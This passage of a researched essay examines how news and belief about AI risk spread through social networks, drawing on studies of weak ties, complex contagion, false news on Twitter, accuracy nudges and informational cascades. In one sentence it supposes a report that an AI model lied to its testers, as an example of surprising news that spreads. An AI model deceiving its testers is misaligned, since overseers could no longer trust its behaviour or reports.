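Weak ties led to more jobs than strong ones, but results for the very weakest ties depended on how tie strength was measured. Based on shared contacts, moderately weak ties produced the most jobs, and ties between people with almost no contacts in common produced fewer. Based on messages, the weakest ties produced the most. The most useful contact was therefore someone the member rarely wrote to but shared some acquaintances with. Bojinov, Rajkumar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Which Connections Really Help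 You Find a Job?* that such a contact belongs to different social circles but shares enough interests for the information to be useful. Strong ties helped more in less digital industries.

Earlier studies, which only observed who got jobs, had suggested that strong ties were more valuable. Sinan Aral, a co-author of the LinkedIn experiment, told MIT News that the new evidence pointed in the opposite direction. Random assignment changed the conclusion, but most of what is known about how AI risk claims spread comes from observation alone.

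Sharing a link takes a second, and job seekers need little persuading that a vacancy is worth knowing about. Neither experiment required people to accept a strange idea, or one their colleagues might laugh at.

### Why one source may not be enough

Damon Centola and Michael Macy argued in 2007 that many behaviours and beliefs do not spread in the way Granovetter described. Centola later reviewed the research that followed, with Guilbeault and Becker, in *Complex Contagions* (2018). The review starts with HIV, which spread quickly through networks of weak ties that largely failed to spread the measures that prevent it. A virus is a *simple contagion* because a single contact can transmit it. A preventive measure is usually a *complex contagion* because people take it up only after contact with several others who have done so, and repeated contact with the same person does not count as several.

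Centola and Macy gave several reasons why people might wait for more than one source. Some things, such as fax machines, are worth more when other people have them. Doctors who were unsure about a new treatment waited until several colleagues had used it, even when it had formal approval. Company boards avoided new management practices until several similar firms had adopted them, because they feared for their reputations.

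All of these reasons could apply to AI risk. An engineer may support a pause in development only if rival companies pause too. A minister's adviser who can't assess a technical argument may wait to see whether other advisers accept it. Agreement from one distant acquaintance also does little to ease the fear of looking like a crackpot, which Bostrom thought had kept academics away from the subject. Repeating a claim is much less risky than resigning over it. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (Lorenzetti, Szekely and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer model of how social norms spread. In the model, norms that required little sacrifice could spread as simple contagions where people conformed little, while norms that required more sacrifice spread as complex contagions in conformist societies. The same person might therefore repost a warning after seeing it once but need to hear it from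 several colleagues before changing jobs.

A field experiment in Malawi supports the theory. According to Guilbeault and colleagues, Beaman and co-authors (2015) randomly assigned 200 villages to different ways of introducing pit planting, a technique that can raise maize yields in dry areas. In some villages, they trained farmers selected using a model that assumes people need several sources before they adopt a technique. In others, they trained farmers picked by local experts. After three years, the technique had not spread at all in 45% of the villages where local experts picked the farmers. Uptake was 56% more likely in villages where the model was used.

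If the theory is right, famous people should be less effective at spreading difficult ideas than the size of their audiences suggests. McDermott (2021), in *Well-connected members of tight-knit groups spread controversial ideas*, describes Guilbeault and Centola's study of how a microfinance programme spread through 43 Indian villages. A measure based on whether a household belonged to tight-knit groups with many ties to other such groups better predicted which households would spread the programme than measures that treat ideas like viruses. Hana Shepherd, a sociologist who did not take part, cautioned that the simulation showed when the model works but not when it fails. In practice, fame and closeness can work together, since a reader who hears of Geoffrey Hinton's warning in the news may then discuss it with three colleagues.

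### A ring of a hundred people

In a simple model, a hundred people stand in a ring, numbered in order, and each knows the two nearest people on either side. Everyone has a *threshold* of two, meaning that they adopt a belief once two of their contacts have. Persons 1 and 2 start with the belief. Persons 3 and 100 each know both of them, so they adopt it in the first round. Persons 4 and 99 then each know two people who have adopted it, so they adopt it in the second. The belief spreads by one person on each side per round and reaches everyone in 49 rounds.

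Adding one long tie, between persons 1 and 50, saves one round. Person 50 has an adopter among their contacts from the start but needs two, so no one at that end of the ring adopts until the spread from neighbor to neighbor has almost reached them. If everyone needed only one, person 50 would adopt at once and adoption would spread from there too, cutting the total from 25 rounds to 13.

The long tie hinders the spread if it replaces a short one. Suppose person 3 loses touch with person 4 and gets to know person 50 instead. Person 4 now knows only one adopter, person 2, and person 5 knows only person 3. Because the threshold is two, the advance stops there, and the belief has to travel round the ring in the other direction.

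| Rounds until all 100 adopt | Ring alone | One long tie added | One short tie replaced by a long one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of one | 25 | 13 | 14 |
| Threshold of two | 49 | 48 | 95 |

Centola and Macy's argument depends on the last column. People have limited time for friendships, so a network with more long ties generally has fewer short ones. When people need several sources, clusters must be linked by *wide bridges*, which are made of several ties, so that someone on the far side can hear from more than one person. Hana's tie to Dev is a narrow bridge because it is the laboratory's only contact with her newsletter.

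Centola tested the idea in an online experiment published in 2010. He recruited 1,528 people to a health website and gave each a set of anonymous "health buddies". In one kind of network, people's buddies were mostly buddies of one another, as in the ring. In the other, he rewired the ties at random but kept each person's number of buddies the same. When a participant registered for a health forum, their buddies received an email about it. On average, 54% of people in the clustered networks registered, compared with 38% in the random ones, and the behaviour spread about four times faster. Centola had assigned people to the networks at random, so the difference can't be due to friends who were alike from the start. The result clearly favours clustering, though registering for a free forum is a fairly mild commitment.

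### The reply: people sometimes adopt early

In the ring, nobody adopts after hearing from only one person. In *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2019) point out that real people often do, even in studies that others cite as evidence for complex contagion. They kept the threshold of two but sometimes let a person adopt with only one adopting contact.

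This small change removes the worst effect of a missing tie. In the last column of the table, person 4 will sooner or later adopt the belief with person 2 as their only source, and it can start spreading again. As the stretch of converted people grows, more long ties lead out of it. Eventually two of these ties reach the same distant person, who then has the two sources they need.

Eckles and colleagues compared a ring of 1,000 people like the one above with a network in which half of the ties were random, with an average of four contacts per person in both. The belief spread faster in the second network once the chance of adopting after one contact exceeded about 0.74% per round. They also proved that replacing only a few short ties with long ones slows the spread, which agrees with the table. If everyone keeps their short ties and gains some long ones, the belief spreads faster even if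 nobody adopts after one contact. The time to fill the ring then grows roughly with *n*^(2/3), where *n* is the number of people, instead of with *n*. A ring 1,000 times larger would take about 100 times as long to fill, instead of 1,000 times.

Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, tried to establish when each side is right. In their model, each exposure to an adopter converts a person with probability *p*₁ if they have met fewer adopters than a threshold, and with a higher probability *p*₂ once they have met enough. Adopters influence others for a limited time *T*. Random ties reach more people but give each person less reinforcement than clustered ties do, so a network can't maximize both reach and reinforcement.

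Clustered networks did better when a single source almost never led to adoption (*p*₁ close to zero) and several sources nearly always did (*p*₂ close to one). They also did better when people stopped being influential soon after adopting and when two sources were enough. Even in the most favourable case that Wan and colleagues tried, clustered networks did better by at least five percentage points in only 22% of the combinations of *p*₁ and *p*₂. That figure describes the model's settings, and nobody knows how often real beliefs have each combination. Clustering gave a clear advantage only when several sources made adoption about twice as likely per exposure as one source did, and studies of peer influence rarely find such a large ratio. Wan and colleagues think that Centola's experiment favoured clustering partly because its participants had few contacts and probably influenced one another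 only briefly.

The model also gives the value of *p*₁ above which a belief can sustain itself on random ties alone. If everyone has *k* contacts, it is

*p*₁* = 1 − (1 − 1/(*k* − 1))^(1/*T*).

With ten contacts and one round of influence, each exposure must have at least an 11% chance of convincing someone. If adopters remain influential for five rounds, the minimum falls to 2.3%, and for twenty rounds to 0.6%. People who become worried about AI often talk about it for years, which favours long ties unless a single source has almost no chance of convincing anyone.

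### How many sources would people want?

Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues measured thresholds directly in *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?* (2025). They offered 399 people a choice between a certain 100 points and a draw from an urn of 40 balls, which paid 300 points for a blue ball and nothing for an orange one. The points were worth real money. Participants said whether they would draw if none, one, two, three or all four of their peers had chosen to. In some rounds the researchers hid the colours of some balls, so that the peers' choices might be informative.

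When participants could see that 90% of the balls were blue, 83% were willing to draw after at most one peer had. When half of the balls were hidden and 90% of the visible ones were blue, only 36% were, and the average threshold among those willing to draw at all rose from 0.3 peers to 1.6. The chance of catastrophe from AI is much harder to judge than the contents of an urn, so by this reasoning people should want several sources before they believe in it. However, some people had low thresholds in every version of the urn. When Lazzaro and colleagues put the measured thresholds into simulated networks, long ties never reduced the spread, and they helped most when a moderate number of people had low thresholds. If the draw looked unattractive, hardly anyone adopted, however the ties were arranged.

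Whether someone believes a claim may depend as much on their existing opinions as on the claim itself. In Aiyappa, Flammini and Ahn's model (*Emergence of simple and complex contagion dynamics from weighted belief networks*, 2024), people try to keep their beliefs consistent with one another. For example, a tennis fan who admires Roger Federer and hates match fixing hears that Federer fixed a match. He can't accept the claim without giving up another belief, so he resists it, and it takes repeated exposure to change his mind. People can accept a claim much more easily when it resolves a contradiction in their views. In the simulations, claims that conflicted with existing beliefs spread like complex contagions, while claims that resolved a contradiction spread like simple ones.

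The two clusters of opinion in Field's survey of AI experts suggest who might be persuaded by one source and who might need several. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool held opinions that fit together well, so a warning from one acquaintance would unsettle all of them. Someone who already finds AI alarming but can't say why may need only one good article. If so, the same warning could spread by simple contagion among people who are already uneasy, but by complex contagion among those confident that AI can be controlled. This is an inference from a model and a survey, and no respondent reported how many sources had formed their opinions.

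### Friends who were already alike

People with more worried friends may well be more worried themselves, but this would not show that worry spreads. The same pattern could come from homophily, where worried people befriend others like themselves.

An invented population illustrates the problem. Half of its members enjoy speculative arguments, and 40% of these come to worry about AI through their own reading. In the other half, only 5% do. Everyone has ten friends, each with a 90% chance of being in the same half as them. Nobody influences anyone else. A researcher who knew only who was friends with whom, and who was worried, would find the following.

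| Worried friends out of ten | Share of people who are worried |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 35% |
| 4 | 39% |

One worried friend seems to make little difference, the second and third seem to make a large one, and after that the effect levels off. This pattern arises only because someone with several worried friends almost certainly belongs to the half of the population that enjoys speculation, but a complex contagion with a threshold of two or three would look the same.

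Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas showed in 2011 that this difficulty is general. If an unmeasured trait affects both whom people befriend and what they come to believe, observations of the network can't separate influence from similarity. Knowing who adopted a belief first is not enough, because the trait may also cause some people to adopt it sooner. Controlling for age, profession or politics works only if those variables fully capture the relevant trait, and few surveys record traits such as a taste for speculative argument.

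The problem weakens much of the evidence for complex contagion. Guilbeault and colleagues cite research finding that most tweets spread as complex contagions, which is surprising because retweeting takes so little effort. But people in the same cluster of Twitter users have similar interests and could repost the same message without waiting for one another.

In *Distinguishing simple and complex contagion processes on networks*, Cencetti, Contreras and colleagues (2023) use the order in which people adopt and the number of contacts each has to tell one kind of contagion from another. In a simple contagion, for example, well-connected people tend to adopt early. They tested the method on contagions simulated on real records of contact in workplaces, schools and a hospital, and it was right more than 70% of the time even with data on only 20% of the people. Every simulation involved contagion,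 so the test does not show how the method would treat a population like the invented one, in which nothing spreads. Applying the method to AI risk would also require the dates on which many people became worried, and most people would struggle to name theirs.

### AI news on Bluesky

The most relevant data on AI come from Bluesky, a social media site similar to X. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) followed seventeen groups of users, six related to AI and eleven from academic disciplines. The groups were drawn from "starter packs", lists of accounts that users recommend to newcomers. The study counted who posted about DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model released on 20 January 2025. Public attention peaked a week later, when DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's US App Store and the chipmaker Nvidia lost roughly $590 billion in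 market value.

Huynh and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of the news itself from the effect of the accounts people followed. They estimated the first from users who followed nobody currently posting about DeepSeek, comparing the rate at which these users began to post on 27 January with the rate on an ordinary day. They expressed the second as a reproduction number, a measure borrowed from epidemiology. Posting can initially grow through follows alone if the number is above 1, but dies out below 1 unless outside news sustains it.

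| Group | Share who posted about DeepSeek | Direct reaction, compared with an ordinary day | Reproduction number at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activists for AI | 19.8% | 112 times | 1.81 |
| Activists against AI | 16.0% | 110 times | 1.08 |
| AI research | 10.7% | 19 times | 1.37 |
| Computer science | 9.7% | 78 times | 1.46 |
| Economics | 5.1% | 342 times | 1.03 |
| Genetics and biotechnology | 2.0% | 76 times | 0.74 |

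Posting did not always spread strongly within groups that reacted strongly to the news. Activists for and against AI reacted almost equally on the day of the news, but the opponents' posting peaked after a day and a half and the supporters' after nearly three days. Computer scientists and geneticists had similar direct reactions, but posting spread from followed accounts to their followers about twice as strongly among the computer scientists. Geneticists followed one another more densely, so having more ties was not enough to make the subject spread.

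Those results measure attention. The study counted anyone who typed "deepseek" as engaged, whether they admired the model, feared it or had lost money on Nvidia shares. A model release also differs from a warning about AI, and the study did not measure what people believed about either. It also cannot show whether people needed several sources before posting, because its equations assume simple contagion, in which every additional engaged account adds the same amount to the chance of posting.

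Homophily may also have inflated the figures for spread. Users who followed nobody posting about DeepSeek were probably less interested in AI than the rest of their group. If users whose contacts were more interested in AI reacted more strongly to the same headlines, the model would wrongly count the difference as spread. AI researchers and computer scientists began posting soon after the release on 20 January. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that the model also wrongly counts this early reaction as spread through the network, because it allows for outside news on only one day. They give no margins of error, and only about 69 of the 349 activists for AI posted, so the gap between the two activist groups could be partly due to chance.

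### How people come to worry about AI

The experimenters at Facebook and LinkedIn did not ask anyone about AI risk, and neither did Centola or Lazzaro and colleagues. Their results apply to it only as far as worrying about AI resembles sharing a link, finding a job, joining a forum or betting on an urn. Hearing about a risk closely resembles these, so weak ties very probably spread most of the news about AI risk. Whether they also spread belief in it depends mainly on *p*₁, the chance that one source is enough to convince someone.

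A single source is sometimes enough to move someone to act. Jaan Tallinn says that Yudkowsky alone took him from knowing nothing about AI risk to acting on it, although he heard from Yudkowsky more than once. Ahmed and her colleagues describe an imaginary student who had several sources before she chose her career. Both routes probably exist. In the model of Eckles and colleagues, long ties are useful as long as a few people respond to a single source, as Tallinn did.

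Surveys of how people came to work on AI safety could show which route is more common. Asking how someone first heard of the subject identifies only the tie that brought the news. To learn about belief, researchers would also have to ask how many separate people or publications respondents had come across before they took the subject seriously, and whether they knew any of those people personally. Even then, the surveys would leave out everyone who heard the same things and did nothing. If 80% of safety researchers had three friends in the field before they joined, that would mean little unless we knew how many people with three such friends never joined.

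Field's reading experiment is closer to a direct test, because it assigned exposure at random and measured belief. It found no clear effect, which is consistent with people needing several sources, but also with one source convincing 2% of its readers, or one or two of his 87 participants. An effect that small could spread a belief widely, even though most surveys couldn't detect it. According to Wan and colleagues' formula, if each person has a hundred contacts and there is a single round of influence, a belief can sustain itself on random ties when each exposure succeeds about 1% of the time.

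A better experiment would randomly assign people to hear the same warning once from one acquaintance, three times from one acquaintance, or once each from three acquaintances who don't know one another. Researchers would ask them weeks later what they believed. Comparing the last two groups would separate the effect of repetition from the effect of having several sources. Outside an experiment, people often can't tell whether they are hearing from several sources or repeatedly from one. Goran's three exposures in the ministry would meet a threshold of three, but all of them originated with Ben.

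## Does being passed on by many people test a claim?

Ben's test result reached Emil and Farah only because Dev and Hana each thought it worth repeating. Dev works beside Ben and might have repeated it out of loyalty. Hana hardly knows the laboratory and may lose readers if she prints nonsense. The best argument for trusting loose networks depends on people like her, because a claim that crosses many weak ties has persuaded many people who owed its author no loyalty. If each of them is slightly more likely to stop a false claim than a true one, the claims that survive a long chain should be true much more often than the ones that entered it.

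### Five strangers in a row

In a simple model, each person who hears a true claim passes it on with probability *p*, and each person who hears a false one passes it on with probability *q*. A true claim survives *n* independent relays with probability *p*^*n* and a false one with probability *q*^*n*, so survival multiplies the odds that a claim is true by (*p*/*q*)^*n*.

Suppose a claim has a one in ten chance of being true, so the odds are 1 to 9, and five people in turn pass it on. If each person passes on a true claim with probability *p* = 0.3 and a false one with probability *q* = 0.2, each relay multiplies the odds by 1.5, and five relays multiply them by about 7.6. The odds are then 7.6 to 9, or a 46% chance that the claim is true. Nobody in this chain is a good judge, since each person would pass on two false claims for every three true ones if they saw equal numbers of both. Still,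 if eleven such people passed the claim on, the chance that it is true would rise above 90%.

| What the five people do | Odds of truth multiplied by | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| All five check (*p* = 0.3, *q* = 0.2) | 7.6 | 46% |
| Only the first checks, and the rest repeat true and false claims equally often | 1.5 | 14% |
| All five favour false claims (*p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.3) | 0.13 | 1.4% |

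Someone at the end of the chain receives the same message in all three cases.

The formula covers a single chain, but in practice many people hear a claim at each step, and the silence of those who don't repeat it is evidence too. Suppose a hundred people read a claim and decide independently whether to repeat it, with *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.2 as before. If thirty of them repeat it, the odds that it is true rise about 17-fold. If twenty repeat it, the odds fall about 13-fold, because twenty is the number expected if the claim is false. Yet twenty strangers vouching for a claim looks impressive to a reader who doesn't know that eighty others read it and did nothing. With an audience of a hundred, somebody will almost certainly repeat the claim whether or not it is true, so the existence of a chain is very weak evidence for it.

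The filter works only if people are able to judge claims, do so independently, and prefer true claims to exciting ones. Online, people often don't judge independently. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) cites a finding that seeing a friend's "like" on Facebook doubles the chance that a user will like the same thing. Copying can be sensible, since the friend may know something, but a copied judgement adds no new check. A run of copied judgements, called an information cascade, therefore belongs in the second row of the table.

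People along the chain vary a great deal in their ability to check a claim. Dev could have rerun Ben's test, but Hana probably couldn't, and an official in a ministry almost certainly couldn't. Even many of the AI experts in Field's survey barely knew the vocabulary of AI safety. For people who can't tell a sound result from an unsound one, *p* equals *q*, and any number of them can pass a claim along without changing the odds that it's true. They may still refuse to repeat claims that sound silly, but this helps only if silly-sounding claims are more often false.

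### What Twitter users passed on

The largest body of evidence on whether people prefer true claims comes from Twitter. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, studied about 126,000 rumour *cascades* that about 3 million people spread from 2006 to 2017. A cascade is an original tweet and all the retweets that descend from it, so a rumour that ten people tweet separately has ten cascades. Six fact-checking organizations had investigated the rumours, and their verdicts agreed 95% to 98% of the time.

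True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Users were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one, after allowing for the original account's age, activity and following. Bots did not explain the difference, since they sped up true and false news about equally. Follower counts did not explain it either, since the people who spread false news had fewer followers. If a false claim were 70% more likely than a true one to be passed on at every step of the invented chain, five relays would lower the chance that a claim is true from 10% to under 1%.

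Vosoughi and colleagues suspected that novelty was part of the reason. They compared rumours with a sample of the tweets that about 5,000 users had seen in the previous 60 days, and found that false rumours were less like those tweets than true ones were. Replies to false rumours expressed more surprise and disgust. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion* found more words of fear, disgust and surprise in the false rumours themselves. These findings don't prove that novelty or fear causes retweets, as Vosoughi and colleagues acknowledge about novelty.

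If surprise makes people more likely to repeat a claim, it would distort the picture of AI even when every claim is accurate. A report that a model lied to its testers is more surprising than a report that another model did as it was told. People who repeat whatever surprises them will pass on the first and drop the second, and their readers will think models lie more often than they do. Dismissals of AI can spread for the same reason, since a claim that the latest model is useless is surprising when everyone else is praising it.

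Fact-checkers choose what to investigate, and they may choose rumours that spread unusually. Vosoughi and colleagues therefore had three students check 13,240 other cascades, and false rumours again spread further and faster. But an algorithm designed to detect rumours had picked those cascades, so neither sample is good evidence of how true statements spread when nobody disputes them. This matters less for AI risk, where people dispute nearly everything. A bigger obstacle is that fact-checkers can't label a forecast or a probability true or false in time for researchers to study how it spread.

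Other data are less clear, so the 70% figure may not hold generally. An earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook found that true rumours were shared more often than false ones, on average, and that the chains of sharing were almost the same length. Vosoughi and colleagues discount it because it was smaller and predated the growth of false news after 2013. *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023), which covers Chile's protests and the COVID-19 pandemic, found that false content took two hours to reach a size that true content reached in six, but only one of its three statistical comparisons between the shapes of true and false cascades was clearly significant.

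In the Twitter data, however, a larger share of true rumours than of false ones had more than 1,000 separate cascades, meaning that more than 1,000 people posted the story without retweeting anyone. Many separate cascades may therefore be a better sign of truth than many retweets, although a thousand people can easily start separate cascades after reading the same newspaper.

### What remains after matching by size

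False cascades were also *deeper*, with more steps between the original tweet and the last retweet, and *broader*, with more people at a single step. A long chain may not itself be a warning sign, though. A cascade of 10,000 people has more room for long chains than a cascade of ten, so false stories might have longer chains merely because they reach more people.

Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, used the same Twitter data to compare true and false cascades that had reached the same number of people. The differences in shape almost entirely disappeared. If a true story and a false one had each reached 100 people, nobody could have told them apart by their pattern of retweets, according to Stanford University's *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021). The method can detect differences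 where they exist, since petitions, videos, pictures and news still differed from one another after the same matching.

Juul's *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?* explains the result with simple epidemic models. In these models, large outbreaks are more common when a disease is more infectious, but among outbreaks of the same size, the probability of each pattern of who infected whom doesn't depend on infectiousness. The observed patterns for true and false news would therefore arise if both spread by the same process and people were more willing to pass on false stories.

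A small difference in how readily people share a claim can make a large difference in how far it spreads. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (Pröllochs and Feuerriegel, 2022) reports from the same data that the average post in a false cascade led directly to 0.977 further retweets, compared with 0.879 in a true one. If each post leads to *R* others on average, and *R* is below 1, the average cascade contains 1/(1 − *R*) posts. That comes to about 43 posts for false stories and 8 for true ones, so an 11% difference in retweets per post produces a fivefold difference in size. The difference per reader was probably larger than 11%, because the accounts in true cascades had on average more than twice as many followers.

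The matching therefore rules out the idea that falsehood spreads by a special route, but *q* was still larger than *p*, which is the finding that matters most for the chain of strangers. Once a story's reach is known, counting the steps it has travelled is also a poor way to judge it.

Pröllochs and Feuerriegel tested the filtering argument more directly. If people pool their knowledge as a rumour spreads, retweets should fall faster for false rumours than for true ones with each step from the original tweet. Posts did attract fewer retweets with each step, but the decline was steeper for true rumours. Pröllochs and Feuerriegel conclude that people were following the herd. Homophily could also explain the result, since a rumour that has travelled several steps has probably moved among people who like that sort of story. Under either explanation, people who retweeted later did not filter out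 falsehoods that earlier ones had missed.

Time was a better test than the number of retweets. Retweeting declined as rumours aged, and it declined faster for false ones, perhaps because new facts came out or because surprise fades quickly. Waiting a few days may therefore be more useful to a reader than counting how many people have repeated a claim. These findings concern only retweets, which reproduce the original wording, whereas people who retell a claim can change it.

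### Knowing better and sharing anyway

People who share a false story may not believe it. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) found that a headline's truth strongly affected whether people judged it accurate but had little effect on whether they would share it. Yet most participants said it was important to share only accurate news. The first experiment had 1,015 participants, according to the preprint, *Understanding and reducing the spread of misinformation online*.

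People could have filtered these headlines but mostly didn't. Pennycook and colleagues argue that people want to be accurate but are distracted by other things when they decide what to share. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) argues instead that people share news for the same social reasons that they gossip, and that truth was never their main concern. A reminder to think about accuracy should help a good deal if distraction is the problem, but less if people share to amuse their friends.

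Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, combined 20 experiments that their group had run between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. Reminders about accuracy reduced people's willingness to share false headlines by 10% compared with a control group. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* reports that in the same experiments, the reminders increased "sharing discernment", the gap between people's willingness to share true and false headlines, by 72%. Both figures can be right because the gap was small to begin with. If people would share 34 of 100 true headlines and 30 of 100 false ones, a reminder that cuts the 30 to 27 widens the gap from 4 to 7, an increase of 75%.

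With those example rates, five relays would raise the chance that a claim is true from 10% to 17% without reminders, and to 26% if everyone had one. Small improvements add up along a chain, as long as they occur at every step. But in the example people slightly favour true headlines, whereas Twitter users favoured false stories. One likely reason is that researchers pick the headlines in a survey, while stories on Twitter compete for attention. Pröllochs and Feuerriegel point out that people who write false rumours often design them to be shared, which is easier when they don't have to be accurate.

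In *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, an independent team (Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden, 2021) repeated one of the experiments, on headlines about COVID-19, with 701 people and found no effect. They then recruited 882 more, as their two-stage plan allowed, and found a small effect in the combined data. The gap between true and false headlines was 0.14 standard deviations among people who had the reminder and 0.10 among those who hadn't. If the reminder made no difference, a result this large would occur by chance 1.7% of the time, before any correction for testing twice. Reminders probably work, but less well than you would expect from the 72%.

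Reminders that some stories are likely to be false can also reduce the sharing of true ones. In *Good news or bad news?*, an experiment with high school students, a reminder that cheerful stories were more likely to be false made the students less willing to share false items, but also slightly less willing to share true ones. Sharing becomes a better filter only if the chance of passing on a false claim (*q*) falls by a larger proportion than the chance of passing on a true one (*p*).

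Most of this research concerns ordinary news, which people can often judge from general knowledge. In the experiment by Roozenbeek and colleagues, the reminder had more effect on headlines that participants already thought inaccurate. So it would probably make people who find AI catastrophe far-fetched less likely to share a sound warning, and worried people less likely to share a sound reassurance. We also don't know how reminders affect the people who share most. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* notes that the surveys may have missed the "super-spreaders" who pass on a great deal of misinformation, and a newsletter with thousands of readers influences what circulates more than most of its readers do.

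### When researchers hear less

Scientists can collect new evidence about a claim as well as repeat or drop it. Zollman used a computer model in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) to show that they can do better when not everyone hears about every result at once.

The model is a *two-armed bandit*, in which a gambler chooses between two slot machines. He knows that the old one pays out half the time. The new one pays out slightly more or slightly less often, and he can find out which only by playing it. If the new machine is better but he goes back to the old one after a run of bad luck, he learns nothing more about the new one and may never discover his mistake. In Zollman's version, several researchers choose between an old treatment and a new one. Each uses whichever seems better, sees the results of the colleagues they are in contact with, and revises their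 opinion by the rules of probability.

Zollman gives an example with four researchers who put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The last two try it. It is better, but both happen to get results that count mildly against it. Each such result has a 40% chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse, so two occur together 16% of the time when the treatment is better. Once all four researchers see both results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. None of them now thinks the new treatment is probably better, so nobody tries it again. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have put the chance at about 56%, and her next experiment might have offset the misleading result.

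Zollman then simulated larger groups. In a *cycle*, researchers stand in a ring and see the results of one neighbour on each side. In a *complete network*, everyone sees everyone's results. The complete network reached a conclusion much faster, but the cycle was more often right, because a run of unlucky results misled only a few people and the others kept testing the new treatment. The *wheel*, a cycle with one person connected to everybody, fell between the two. Economists had called such people a "royal family", and the field of AI risk has a few, whose results and opinions everyone follows. But when Zollman examined every possible network of up to six people, the total number of links predicted errors better than how concentrated the links were among a few people.

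Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran Zollman's model with other settings and found that the advantage of hearing from fewer colleagues was fragile. Zollman had made the new treatment succeed 50.1% of the time, compared with 50% for the old one. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's lead in accuracy over the complete network shrank to less than two percentage points when the new treatment succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. Larger groups also gained little accuracy from the cycle. With a hundred researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network was right 99.12% of the time and the cycle 100%, but the complete network needed 20 rounds on average and the cycle 1,977.

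Sparse contact helped only when learning was hard because there were few researchers, little data per round and two nearly equal options. In their 2016 preprint, Rosenstock and colleagues had called cutting contact "a robustly poor recommendation". The published article is more cautious and mentions an experiment in which less connected groups of people seemed to do better at difficult searches. It also suggests remedies that don't reduce contact, such as having some researchers keep testing the option that looks worse, or having everyone demand more data before giving up on it.

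Parts of AI safety do resemble the hard case. The field is small, and researchers who give up on a way of making AI safer stop producing evidence about it. If the same few funders and forums persuade everyone to switch to mechanistic interpretability at once, a neglected alternative may never get a second trial. But Rosenstock and colleagues also cite a model by Holman and Bruner in which some participants only want to win others over to their own view. Better-connected networks did best in that model. AI companies have an interest in how people regard their products, so independent researchers could be easier to mislead if they are kept apart. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) found in similar simulations that distrust also has a drawback, because groups took longer to reach the truth when people discounted their neighbours' evidence.

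Zollman's researchers also see their colleagues' actual results and know how much weight to give them, whereas newsletter readers like Emil and Farah have only Hana's account of what Dev said about Ben's test. If Hana had linked to the transcripts and the scoring rule, a technically able reader could have weighed the result without trusting her, Dev or Ben.

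## How much is widespread agreement worth as evidence?

Few people can judge a test result from its transcripts, so most look at how many informed people accept it. But a list of a hundred specialists who agree doesn't show how many of them examined the evidence. If they all did, a reader has good reason to believe them. If only one did and the rest agreed because she is usually right, their agreement is worth little more than her opinion alone.

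### How sensible people end up copying

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagined 100 people choosing in turn between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone knows that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private hint, equally reliable for everyone. Ninety-nine hints favour B, but the person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person works out that the first had a hint for A, which cancels her own hint for B, so she relies on the 51% chance and also goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her hint was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and follows too. All 100 people eat at A, although their hints together make it practically certain that B is better.

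If the second person had acted on her own hint, the third would have known of two hints for B, counting his own, and everyone after him would have gone to B. Following the first person was reasonable for her, but it hid her hint from the people behind her. Banerjee calls this harm to others the "herd externality".

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) named such runs of copying "informational cascades" and calculated how often they lead people to the wrong conclusion. Suppose people decide in turn whether to accept a claim that is equally likely to be true or false. Each person has private evidence that points the right way two times in three, and can see what earlier people decided but not their evidence. Anyone whose information is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

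The first person follows her own evidence and is right with probability 2/3. If she is right, the second person agrees with her when his evidence is also right (2/3), or when it is wrong but a coin flip leads him to copy her (1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6). Both are right with probability 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9, and both are wrong with probability 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they disagree, their decisions cancel out, and the third person is in the same position as the first.

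Once the first two agree, the third copies them even if her own evidence points the other way, because together they probably have more evidence than she does. The fourth person learns nothing from her decision and copies as well, as does everyone after him. The run therefore ends in a wrong cascade with probability

(2/9) ÷ (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7, or about 29%.

In this calculation, once people start copying earlier decisions, further agreement adds no evidence. There is a 95% chance that the copying has begun by the time four people have decided. If a thousand people in a row accept the claim, there is still only a 71% chance that it's true. If two people had judged it separately and both accepted it, the chance would be 80%. If a hundred people had pooled their evidence and taken a majority vote, they would have been wrong about one time in 3,000.

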